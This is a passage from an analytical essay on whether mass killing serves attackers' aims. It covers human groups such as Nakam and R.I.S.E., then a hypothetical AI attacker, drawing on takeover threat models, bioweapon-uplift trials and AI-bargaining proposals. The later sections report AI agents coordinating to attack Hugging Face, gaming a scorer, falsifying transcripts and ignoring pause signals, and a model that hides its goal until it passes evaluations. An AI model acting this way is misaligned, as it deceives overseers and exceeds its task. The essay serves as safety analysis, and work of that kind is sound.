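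An attacker whose aim is killing needs far more destructive power than one who kills to coerce. The bombers in Beirut killed about 300 soldiers and helped to end a military mission. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, and humanity was never close to dying out. A disease that killed 99 percent of today's 8 billion people would still leave about 80 million. An attacker who also wanted to survive and rule would have to control those survivors, or at least keep them from taking revenge.

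### Nakam's plans for revenge

Nakam, whose name is Hebrew for "revenge", was a group of about fifty Holocaust survivors, mostly young, led by the poet and former partisan Abba Kovner. After the war they planned to kill six million Germans, the number of Jews that Germany and its helpers had murdered. They made no demands of Germany, so no German government could have stopped them by complying. But according to The Independent Scholar's review *Dina Porat* (2024), they wanted their revenge to be public and to match the Holocaust in scale.

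Kovner travelled to Palestine to get poison and moral approval. Euronews (2016) reports that accounts differ on whether Chaim Weizmann, later Israel's first president, approved the mass killing or only a smaller attack on a prison camp. British military police intercepted Kovner on the ship back to Europe, and the poison ended up in the sea. Euronews also reports a belief that people in the Jewish leadership betrayed him because they feared an atrocity would damage the case for a Jewish state.

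It is hard to be sure about the betrayal. The leadership did assign someone to watch the group closely. The historian Dina Porat quotes him in *Introduction Excerpt for Nakam* as saying that nobody had told the whole truth about it and that some of those involved were starting to believe the legends.

Nakam then turned to German prisoners held by the Americans. In April 1946 members working at a bakery poisoned about 3,000 loaves meant for a camp near Nuremberg. They hoped to kill 12,000 former members of the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the death camps, according to DW's *Jewish 'Avenger' Harmatz dies at 91* (2016). More than 2,200 prisoners fell ill and 207 went to hospital, but reports of the death toll range from none to 400, according to Nuremberg Media's *Jewish Avengers Poison German POWs With Arsenic* (2021). Even the highest figure is about 3 percent of the number Nakam hoped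 to kill.

Nakam did not need any German's consent, but it did need help from other Jews, whose leaders were trying to establish a state. If the story of the betrayal is true, people on the group's own side stopped the larger plan because a massacre would have harmed their political aims. The smaller attack needed less help but could reach only one camp.

### The R.I.S.E. plot

Two Chicago college students, Allan Schwandner and Steven Pera, planned to kill most of humanity to save nature, then repopulate the planet with a few chosen people. They called their group R.I.S.E., and the journalist Brendan Koerner reports that Schwandner envisaged eight couples as its members.

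Tucker (1999) records in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* that Schwandner and Pera narrowed their target from the whole world to five states around Chicago. They obtained several kinds of disease-causing bacteria and learned to grow them, but never carried out an attack. Police arrested both in January 1972, when Schwandner was 19 and Pera 18, and prosecutors charged them with conspiring to poison Chicago's water supply.

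The plan was more practical with a smaller target, but it no longer served its purpose. Sixteen people would have had no enemies left if they had somehow killed everyone else, but after killing only the residents of five states they would have faced the rest of the United States, including its army. They had no way of ruling even the area they meant to empty.

Tucker says the plot ended because the cultures were discovered. Listverse (2014), a weak source because it is a website of popular lists, adds that alarmed recruits had gone to the authorities. That would be unsurprising, since anyone asked to join had to accept the deaths of nearly everybody they knew.

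Schwandner and Pera fled while on bail and reportedly hijacked a small plane from Jamaica to Cuba. Pera returned in 1975 and received five years' probation. Schwandner apparently died in a Cuban prison in 1974. A fellow prisoner said the prison's director had beaten him to death, according to *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978).

### People who say they want human extinction

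Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, asks who would press a "doomsday button" if everyone had one. Anyone who pressed it to cause extinction would have to want everyone else dead and not care about surviving. This rules out nearly all states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and live in it. Torres finds no notable group that has met both conditions. Even Aum expected its followers to survive the final war it prophesied.

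The remaining candidates Torres lists are individuals with private grudges, radical environmentalists, some religious extremists, and superintelligent AI, which might kill people merely because they were in the way of its goals. A later chapter by Torres, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes seeking extinction from seeking to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation or start an apocalyptic war. R.I.S.E. wanted a chosen few to survive, so it did not seek extinction in this strict sense.

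One of Torres's examples is James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington in 2010. Lee wanted people to stop having children, and Torres thinks he would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. But Lee acted like an ordinary coercer, demanding new television programmes and negotiating for hours before police shot him dead.

Kallenborn and Ackerman quote Pentti Linkola, a Finnish activist and fisherman, who said he would press a button to sacrifice himself if it meant millions of people would die. The button makes the decision much too easy, because it removes the years of secret work, the risk of prison and the many chances to change his mind. Linkola may have meant what he said, but he died in 2020, aged 87, without any known attempt to kill anyone.

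One example can't show how often such statements lead to action, and neither can Torres's cases, which are mostly people who had already turned violent. Estimating the risk would require following a large number of people who express the wish and counting how many try to fulfil it.

Even if very few people want to kill everyone, they could matter if the necessary weapons became easy to make. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, part of a series critical of such warnings, Thorstad (2023) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's version of this argument. Ord accepts that the motive is very rare but says the spread of biological technology could make the number of capable people thousands or millions of times larger. As an invented example, if one person in 10 million would seriously try to kill everyone, the chance that at least one would try is about 0.1 percent among 10,000 people with the means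 to do it alone, and about 63 percent among 10 million.

Kallenborn and Ackerman agree that at least a few individuals almost certainly have such a wish. They are less worried than one might expect from the arithmetic, because an attack on this scale is much harder for one person than for a group, and members of a group would usually have to share the motive. If the work takes five people, the would-be killer has to find four others who share his wish, and anyone he misjudges may call the police. Few ideologies can unite such a group. The candidates they list are beliefs that the world must end before a better one can begin, extreme environmentalism, and the philosophical view that reducing suffering matters above all else. They know of no armed group that has openly adopted the last of these.

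They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near or medium term. That conclusion depends largely on the limits of human skill and the difficulty of recruiting, so it could stop holding if one person became able to do the work of many.

### Why governments choose mass killing

Governments have killed far more civilians than terrorists have. In *Final solutions*, a doctoral thesis he later turned into a book, Valentino (2001) argues that mass killing usually begins with a small group of powerful political or military leaders. They choose it to achieve their most important aims or remove their most serious threats, and often carry it out without active support from most of society. His cases include the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Nazi Germany, Rwanda and Guatemala. According to a description of the book, he defines mass killing as the intentional killing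 of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years.

On this view, killing is a means even when it looks like an end in itself. Communist leaders who wanted to reorganise farming killed people who resisted, and armies killed villagers who fed guerrillas. Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay tested the second pattern on wars from 1945 to 2000 in *"Draining the Sea"* (2004). They found that governments were much more likely to resort to mass killing when guerrillas had strong civilian support and posed a serious military threat.

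The argument fits genocide less well. Valentino argues that leaders tend to turn to mass killing after less violent policies have failed or come to seem impractical. In *Final Solutions*, his review of the book in The Wilson Quarterly, Gregory Stanton objects that the Ottoman government deported Armenians into the Syrian desert as a method of killing them, and that Hutu extremists in Rwanda let no Tutsi escape. He also argues that planning the death camps carefully was a rational means to an irrational end, a Europe without Jews.

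Stanton is right that a well-organised strategy can still serve a delusion. German leaders treated Jews as a deadly threat, though Jewish civilians threatened nobody. Calling the Holocaust a response to a threat therefore describes what the killers believed without explaining why they believed it. But this objection doesn't refute Valentino's main point that a few leaders who control a state can organise killing on a scale that popular hatred alone does not achieve.

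### Attacks on civilians in war

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Alexander Downes studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that governments tend to target enemy civilians in two situations. The first is a long war of attrition with heavy losses, when they grow desperate to win or to save their own soldiers' lives. The second is a war of conquest in which they want to annex land where enemy civilians live, and they often start expelling or killing those civilians early in the war. Democracies were no less likely than other governments to target civilians, and in wars of attrition they may have been more likely to.

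It is difficult to measure whether attacking civilians helps a government win. A government that does so out of desperation is already doing badly in the war, so a simple count of victories would make the method look worse than it is. A government that wants to annex land usually expects to be the stronger side, which biases the count the other way. Britain's naval blockade of Germany in the First World War contributed to several hundred thousand civilian deaths, but Germany asked for an armistice when its army was losing. This fits the findings of Pape and of Horowitz and Reiter, who attribute the success of bombing to the enemy's military weakness.

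Downes found a case more favourable to the attackers in South Africa. His *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* (2007) examines Britain's war against the Boers, the Dutch-speaking settlers whose guerrillas resisted British rule. British troops burned farms and moved families into camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. Thousands of black Africans died in separate camps. The guerrillas surrendered in May 1902, and their leaders gave the suffering of their families as one reason.

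Downes argues that indiscriminate violence can defeat guerrillas when they depend on a small population in a limited area and have no help from abroad. All three conditions held for the Boers. But Britain also had more than 200,000 soldiers in the country, who built fortified lines across it and hunted the remaining fighters. A group with a chemical weapon but no army could have killed as many people without forcing the Boers to surrender.

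### Control before killing

The governments responsible for the best-known genocides already ruled the places where their victims lived:

| Victims | How the killers came to control them | What happened to the killers' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Armenians, from 1915 | The Ottoman state governed them | The leaders fled in 1918 |
| European Jews, 1941–45 | Germany and its allies governed or had conquered the territory | Germany surrendered in 1945 |
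| Cambodians, 1975–79 | The Khmer Rouge had won a civil war | Vietnam invaded and removed them |
| Rwandan Tutsi, 1994 | The government and its militias held most of the country | A Tutsi-led rebel army won within about 100 days |

The Holocaust shows most clearly how killing depended on control. Fewer than 200,000 of the roughly six million victims were German Jews. Germany could reach most of the others only after its armies occupied their countries. Where German control was weaker, more people survived. In 1943 Danes helped over 7,000 Jews escape to Sweden, and Bulgaria's government refused to deport the Jews living within its pre-war borders.

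Because the killers were in control, they had roads, trains, registers of names, and soldiers to stop people from leaving. In each case in the table, leaders used power they already had, and the killing did not keep them in office. It did not necessarily cause their fall either, since all four governments were defeated in wars that had other causes too.

Definitions exaggerate the pattern somewhat. Barbara Harff's widely used list of genocides and political mass murders, in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), covers only killing by governing elites or by rival authorities in a civil war, so it excludes underground groups however many people they kill. Still, it is hard to think of a group that destroyed a large population without holding territory. The Islamic State, which was not a recognised government, began its mass killing of Yazidis in August 2014 after it had overrun their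 towns.

The European conquest of the Americas is a partial exception. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics following European contact killed 90 percent of the indigenous population. Disease often arrived before European rule and made conquest easier. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, a year before Hernán Cortés captured it. But the Spanish had not planned the epidemic, and they could exploit it to gain power because they had soldiers, many thousands of indigenous allies and, later, settlers. Many of the Spanish were also immune from childhood infections, so the disease weakened them much less than their enemies.

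Mass death from disease can help attackers gain power if they are protected from the disease and have people ready to take over. Neither Nakam nor R.I.S.E. had anything like a group ready to take over.

### Destroying, removing and frightening

An attacker who kills on a mass scale may want to destroy a group, remove it from a piece of land, or frighten the survivors into obedience. People often merge these aims when they ask whether mass killing works. In his book, Valentino similarly distinguishes killing to dispossess people of their land or way of life from killing to coerce those who remain.

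| Aim | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying a group | Too few members survive anywhere to continue it | Survivors rebuild it, perhaps in another country |
| Removing it from land | Its members leave and can't return | They come back, or a third party takes the land |
| Frightening survivors into obedience | They obey without constant force | They resist, flee or join the other side |

The same campaign can succeed by one standard and fail by another. The Ottoman government killed perhaps a million Armenians and drove most of the others from what is now eastern Turkey. Its leaders lost power, but few Armenians ever returned. The campaign therefore succeeded in removing the Armenians but failed to destroy them as a people, since they survived elsewhere and have had an independent state since 1991. In Rwanda, the killers murdered perhaps three-quarters of the Tutsi in the country,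 but the survivors and returning exiles have lived under a Tutsi-led government since 1994.

Terrorising survivors has the most mixed results. Jason Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not. Insurgent attacks fell by about 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. But Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, found that bombing South Vietnamese villages shifted control towards the communist insurgents. Part of the difference may be that Russia had troops throughout Chechnya, while bombed Vietnamese villagers could often turn to the insurgents for protection, though the wars differed in many other ways.

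Frightening people into obedience is a form of coercion, so survivors again have to know who the attacker is and what it wants, and believe that obeying will keep them safe. Guatemala's army had the means to coerce people this way in the early 1980s. It massacred Maya villagers it suspected of helping guerrillas, then forced many of the surviving men into patrols under its command. Soldiers stayed nearby to give orders and punish refusal. If an attacker released a disease and disappeared, the frightened survivors would have nobody to obey.

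## Whether limits of skill, labour and secrecy would bind an AI attacker

Nakam and R.I.S.E. did not need to bargain with anyone. Their obstacles were mostly internal, since they had too few people and too little skill, and their plans could leak. An AI attacker, meaning an AI system that pursues its own goals by force, might not have these weaknesses.

An AI attacker differs from a group of people who use AI as a tool. However good their software is, the group's members can still lose heart, quarrel or go to the police. An AI attacker would have no such members, but it also couldn't do physical work itself. Studies of people helped by AI therefore provide some evidence about scientific knowledge and laboratory work, but almost none about loyalty or patience.

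Militants have started using AI. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, Peter Bergen describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. The group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had trained the group in person. None of this involved mass-casualty weapons. Bergen also cites researchers who think terrorists prefer technology that is reliable and easy to get, but this describes human groups, and an AI attacker might not share their preference.

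The table lists six limits that held back human groups. The last column gives a judgement on whether each would bind a capable AI attacker, meaning one that matches human experts at most work done on a computer. These judgements are uncertain because nobody has observed such an attacker.

| Limit | An example of how it held back a human group | For a capable AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | Aum grew a harmless strain of anthrax | Likely removed |
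| Skilled hands | Aum's chief biologist had little practice at growing bacteria | Largely intact |
| Loyal workers | Only about a dozen members carried out Aum's attacks | Likely removed for computer work |
| Secrecy | The Rajneeshees' own leader exposed the salmonella plot | Weakened |
| Discipline | Recruits attacked civilians against their leaders' wishes | Weakened |
| Patience | Aum rushed its work and jumped between projects | Weakened |

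### Scientific knowledge

*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that Aum failed because it did not understand its weapons, and that a capable AI could have supplied the missing expertise. Expertise is the main obstacle to biological weapons, whereas nuclear weapons also require industrial plants, which advice cannot replace.

AI developers say their systems already have some of this expertise. In June 2026, according to CTC Sentinel, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned that some systems "now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures". In July, the journal published the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism's tests of 27 AI models. Fifteen gave information about mass-casualty weapons beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered real assistance.

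Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with mass-casualty weapons, but this training mainly protects against human users. It would probably not restrain an AI system that had already turned against people.

Answering questions correctly is still easier than making something that works. In 2022 researchers used a drug-discovery system to generate designs for thousands of potentially toxic compounds within hours. Audrey Kurth Cronin pointed out that this did not show that anyone could make the compounds, or that they would be stable and effective. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that they had used AI to create 16 new viruses, none of them pathogens. However, they had a laboratory and the experience to use it.

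"Likely removed" therefore applies only to knowledge that people have written down or that an AI can work out from it. This judgement is based mainly on how well AI systems answer questions. An attacker would still have to run experiments to find out whether the AI's answers were right.

### Skilled hands

The strongest evidence on laboratory work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Seventy-seven could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a short general course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

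In the main test, participants had to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, in that order. Four of the participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five of those without it (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

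The AI group did better on other measures. Sixty-nine percent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

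The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because aseptic technique and judging whether cells are healthy are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial probably understates what an AI attacker could do by directing people. Beginners were in charge and had to know what to ask, whereas an AI attacker could choose an experienced technician, give the instructions itself and check the results. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial made the work easier than a real attacker would find it, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

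The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund Hong and colleagues' trial but had no authority over its design. Earlier hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, were small, short or both, so conclusions depend heavily on this one trial.

An attacker could improve its chances by hiring more people, but each of them might report the plot. Suppose each recruit has a 6 percent chance of completing a difficult laboratory task, about the rate in the trial. With 20 recruits working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or 71 percent. If each recruit also has a 5 percent chance of going to the police, the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent.

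Robots could remove this trade-off, and the trial did not test AI combined with automated laboratories. As long as an AI depends on people for physical work, their manual skill will limit what it can do.

### Copies instead of recruits

An AI attacker could find workers for computer tasks by copying itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a June 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI systems had turned against humanity and were no more capable than people.

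Training such a system would take far more computing power than running one copy. Karnofsky supposed that the first human-level system might arrive around 2036, and estimated that the computing power needed to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, buy more computers and run more copies.

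An AI attacker running as millions of copies would be more like a state than a terrorist cell. In a cell, the same few people have to raise money, develop the weapon and avoid the police. The copies could do all these jobs at once and replace any that were lost.

People could respond by switching off the AIs' computers. Karnofsky argues that the AIs would find property and servers that were safe from shutdown, for example by persuading or threatening people into renting them. He compares a well-defended AI headquarters to the small countries that others hesitate to attack. But getting such a headquarters would probably require human helpers, who could inform on the AI as members of human groups have done.

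Karnofsky repeated the argument in a 2023 podcast interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, warning of an AI "population explosion". His numbers depend on how much more it costs to train a model than to run a copy of it. Copies that had to reason at length or work for days would cost more to run, so there would be fewer of them.

An accident in July 2026 provided some evidence about how large numbers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, work together. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on computer-security exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior,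 reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one experimental model. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they worked together on other ways to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

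Some agents coordinated the attack by giving work to others, who specialised in different parts of it. METR thinks they achieved things together that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. But having many workers did not protect them from a shared mistake, just as money had not protected Aum. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI was not using.

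The agents also depended on computers that other people controlled. Early on 12 July many of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified. METR suspects an outside process ended them, and the attack soon faded. The judgement that a shortage of loyal workers would no longer limit an AI therefore holds only while the AI has computers to run on.

### Secrecy

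Copies of an AI would not expose a plot by confiding in relatives or by informing in exchange for a shorter prison sentence. Aum could not safely ask outside specialists to check its work, but an AI with broad expertise could check its own.

During the Hugging Face breach, METR followed 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90 percent quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. A copy of the METR report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and took no part. This refusal shows that an AI attacker could not assume that every agent would go along, although an agent that refuses to join may still not report the attack.

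Computer records might partly replace informers. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack obtained more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of those transcripts, apparently as small tests to help them deceive the automated scorer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but could easily have been sneakier if they had wanted to fool human investigators. Their records are therefore weak evidence of how well a more careful AI could hide.

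The investigators also needed AI to read so much material. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had made up about 5 percent of the attackers. They found no case of it lying to them but could not rule it out. If people rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, an attacker that won over the monitors would stop the systems most likely to report it from doing so.

Human helpers would still be a risk to the attacker. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) suggests that secrecy may matter less than people assume. It describes a scenario in which volunteers openly help a hostile AI because they find it exciting or profitable, while officials dismiss the warnings. Its examples of careless security at AI companies make slow responses believable, but they do not show that people would knowingly help an AI attack others.

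The need for secrecy limits an AI less than it limits a human group, mainly because fewer people need to know the plan. It would limit an AI even less if nobody could trust the systems that check the records.

### Discipline

Many people join terrorist groups for friendship or status, and their leaders struggle to control them. Copies of one AI might have fewer private motives. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were often willing to put themselves at some disadvantage to help one another. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own exercises so that others could learn from the results. Agents acting as recruiters persuaded other agents to take these risks.

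These sacrifices were smaller than they sound. The recruiters looked for agents that had little computing budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own version minutes before finishing, because the experiment might have spoiled the agent's result.

The agents also coordinated poorly. They agreed on signals for pausing work and vetoing plans, but many ignored them. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action nobody intended. Some then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

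METR warns that the AI it used for analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI had also trained the agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain part of their behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted there. One reader on LessWrong objected that the terms of access were too restrictive.

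Poor discipline is probably a weaker limit on an AI attacker than on a human group, but still a limit. The agents cooperated for several days while nearly all of them wanted the same thing. An attack that took months or years would give agents more occasions to disagree.

### Patience and the danger of attacking too soon

An AI can survive failures that would break up a human group, because it can store what it has learned and start again. During the breach, the agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a new agent working on the same exercise with a much larger computing budget. The new agent then directed much of the work.

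But an AI might have reasons to hurry. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that a hostile AI that waits too long may be discovered or replaced by a better model. Some AIs will also overestimate their chances, and the most overconfident one will attack first. Its attack will probably fail and alert everyone before more capable AIs are ready.

Titotal illustrates this with a simulation of a thousand hostile AIs, each of which estimates how many years it needs to prepare. The estimates average ten years, which is the correct figure, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack typically comes after about four years, because the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first.

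The more AIs there are, the more likely it is that at least one attacks too early. If each AI's estimate is equally likely to be too low or too high, the chance that none of *n* independent AIs attacks too early is (1/2)ⁿ, which is 12.5 percent for three AIs and about 0.1 percent for ten.

This assumes the AIs make their mistakes independently. If a thousand copies of one model plan together, they might make a single shared estimate, and the chance that they wait long enough would be 50 percent. An early attack is therefore much less certain if AIs coordinate as Karnofsky imagines.

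Titotal doubts that AIs with different training could cooperate reliably, since even a few reckless ones would make the others distrust the arrangement. Agents based on two different models took part in the Hugging Face breach, but this is weak evidence against that view, because both models came from OpenAI and the agents had little reason to betray one another.

*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to stop it. Any clear warning would have to come from a much weaker system. This is compatible with titotal's argument if people respond to the weaker system's failure before anyone builds a stronger one. *Preparing for a warning shot* considers early warnings more plausible than people once thought, but finds that almost nobody is planning how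 to respond.

The events at OpenAI show that a warning can fail to prevent a larger incident. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May 2026. On 4 July their activity caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused several evaluations, worked on the weakness it had found and replaced the affected system, which erased the agents' messages. It allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. Agents were communicating again the next day, and by 11 July hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face.

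OpenAI deactivated the experimental model after the breach. An attack that killed people would probably provoke a much stronger response, as Aum's did in Japan, so titotal's argument may hold better for lethal attacks than for computer break-ins. Impatience would probably limit an AI less than a human group, because an AI can keep its knowledge after a failure, but the risk of being replaced could still push it to act too soon.

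Cotra considers the breach a major warning and possibly the last clear one, because future agents may hide their tracks better. In late August 2026 she gave her personal forecast that agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. Such an operation would still fall far short of taking over a country.

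## Whether limits of bargaining and rule would bind an AI attacker

An AI that could build a weapon in secret would still have to win concessions from its victims or eliminate them. If it made demands, people would need to know who was making them, understand them and believe that giving in would end the danger. If they gave in, the AI would then have to run whatever it had won.

### Proving who is making the demand

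An AI could prove authorship more easily than most terrorists can, by signing its messages digitally. To show that it controls the weapon, it could publish an encrypted description of an attack beforehand and release the key afterwards.

But a government would also need to know whether the copy it was bargaining with could restrain the others, because that copy's promise would mean little if the rest ignored attempts to stop them. During the Hugging Face breach, agents ignored signals that were supposed to pause or veto a plan.

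Proving that a weapon exists can make it useless. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they stay secret, such as a hidden swarm of drones. An actor can benefit from the first kind just by threatening to use it, but has to use the second kind to benefit from it. Pimpale thinks that usually only states can hold the first kind. An AI whose power depended on unknown software flaws would lose some of that power by demonstrating them, because engineers would start looking for the flaws.

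### Demands and promises

An AI could state its terms precisely in any language and estimate what a government would lose by making each concession. If it had a limited aim, such as keeping a particular set of servers running, it could ask for something a country could grant and survive. But an AI that could always use more resources to further its goal has no obvious stopping point. People would have good reason to treat even its small demands as the start of a maximalist campaign.

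The target's decision again depends on the concession condition, *H*(*p* − *q*) > *C*. An AI might make its threat very believable, which would raise *p*. Its promise to stop would be harder to believe, especially if it demanded computers, money or access to factories, because those would make its next attack worse.

The condition can allow for this by using a different figure, *H*′, for the harm the attacker could do after the target complies. The target then yields when

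*pH* > *C* + *qH*′.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *H* = 100, *p* = 0.8, *C* = 10 and *q* = 0.3. If complying does not strengthen the AI, *H*′ is also 100, so the expected loss is 40 from complying and 80 from refusing, and the target yields. If the concession lets the AI do three times as much damage, the expected loss from complying rises to 10 + 0.3 × 300, or 100, and the target refuses, even though the AI is no more likely to break its word.

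People would also have little experience for estimating *q*. They know roughly what a rebel leader wants and fears, but an AI's aims may be unlike anyone's. An AI could build a record by keeping millions of small promises, much faster than a state builds one through treaties, but a good record from when it was weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

Inspecting the AI might help, since investigators can test a copy of a program thousands of times, which they can't do with a person. But an AI that knows it is being tested can behave well just for the test. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned version of its model Claude. The model reasoned that it should hide its true goal until it had passed all its evaluations.

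### The case that people and AIs could bargain

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, nevertheless think that people and AIs could make credible bargains. They focus mainly on moderately powerful AIs, which people can't reliably control but which would risk losing a war. Under current law, an AI is its developer's property, and the developer will usually want to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the developer's. The AI therefore has a reason to attack first, which gives people a reason to attack before it does.

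Their model gives each side these payoffs:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking yields a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back yields 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given each of them 3,000, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI for attacking doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

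A promise not to delete the AI also doesn't help much. Such a promise mostly transfers value from people to the AI, so people have a reason to break it later. It also works only with some payoffs. If the 5,000 in the table were 3,999, people would have to give an obedient AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

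Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue. People might give an AI computing time in return for a cure for a disease. Each exchange is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. An attack would end all future exchanges. With the payoffs in the table, peace becomes the best response to peace once future trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side.

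War is also wasteful, which leaves room for a deal. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

These bargains are trade, whereas an AI attacker would be using extortion. An AI that had already killed people would have destroyed much of the trust that trade requires. Still, a coercer might borrow from the proposal and make its promises more believable by exchanging small things one at a time, as Israel and Hamas did with hostages and prisoners.

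### The case that they could not

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a contract not to attack would be worthless, because "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue." Trade gives both sides a reason to keep the peace, but mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their model, because a side that expects the other to strike does better to strike too.

The balance of power might also change quickly. A side that expects to lose its lead has a reason to attack while it is still stronger. Political scientists call this a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. People who expect an AI to become much stronger would be in Sparta's position. Salib and Goldstein think that gains from trade can overcome this fear. That seems doubtful if people expect the AI to stop needing them within a few years.

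An overwhelmingly strong AI would have little reason to bargain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, it had a 95 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1 percent of resources. It could expect to end up with about 94 percent of all resources by fighting, so it would accept peace only if people kept less than 6 percent. Salib and Goldstein agree that cooperation with an all-powerful AI is impossible.

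They would also deny AIs any general right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep secrets, because each would make peace less stable. An AI attacker would probably already be doing all three.

The LessWrong post *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* supports making deals with AIs but doubts that legal personhood for them is desirable or feasible. It lists unsolved problems, such as verifying that an AI has complied and ensuring that it spends its payment acceptably. The model also treats humanity as a single player, but a company, a later government or a rival country might switch off an AI that one government had promised to leave running. Salib and Goldstein reply that law can coordinate many people's behaviour, which is plausible within one country but much less so between enemies.

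The arguments against bargaining seem stronger when the stakes are higher. A moderately powerful AI could probably trade information or services for something of limited value. It would have much more trouble persuading a country to give up its means of resisting the next demand.

### Winning supporters

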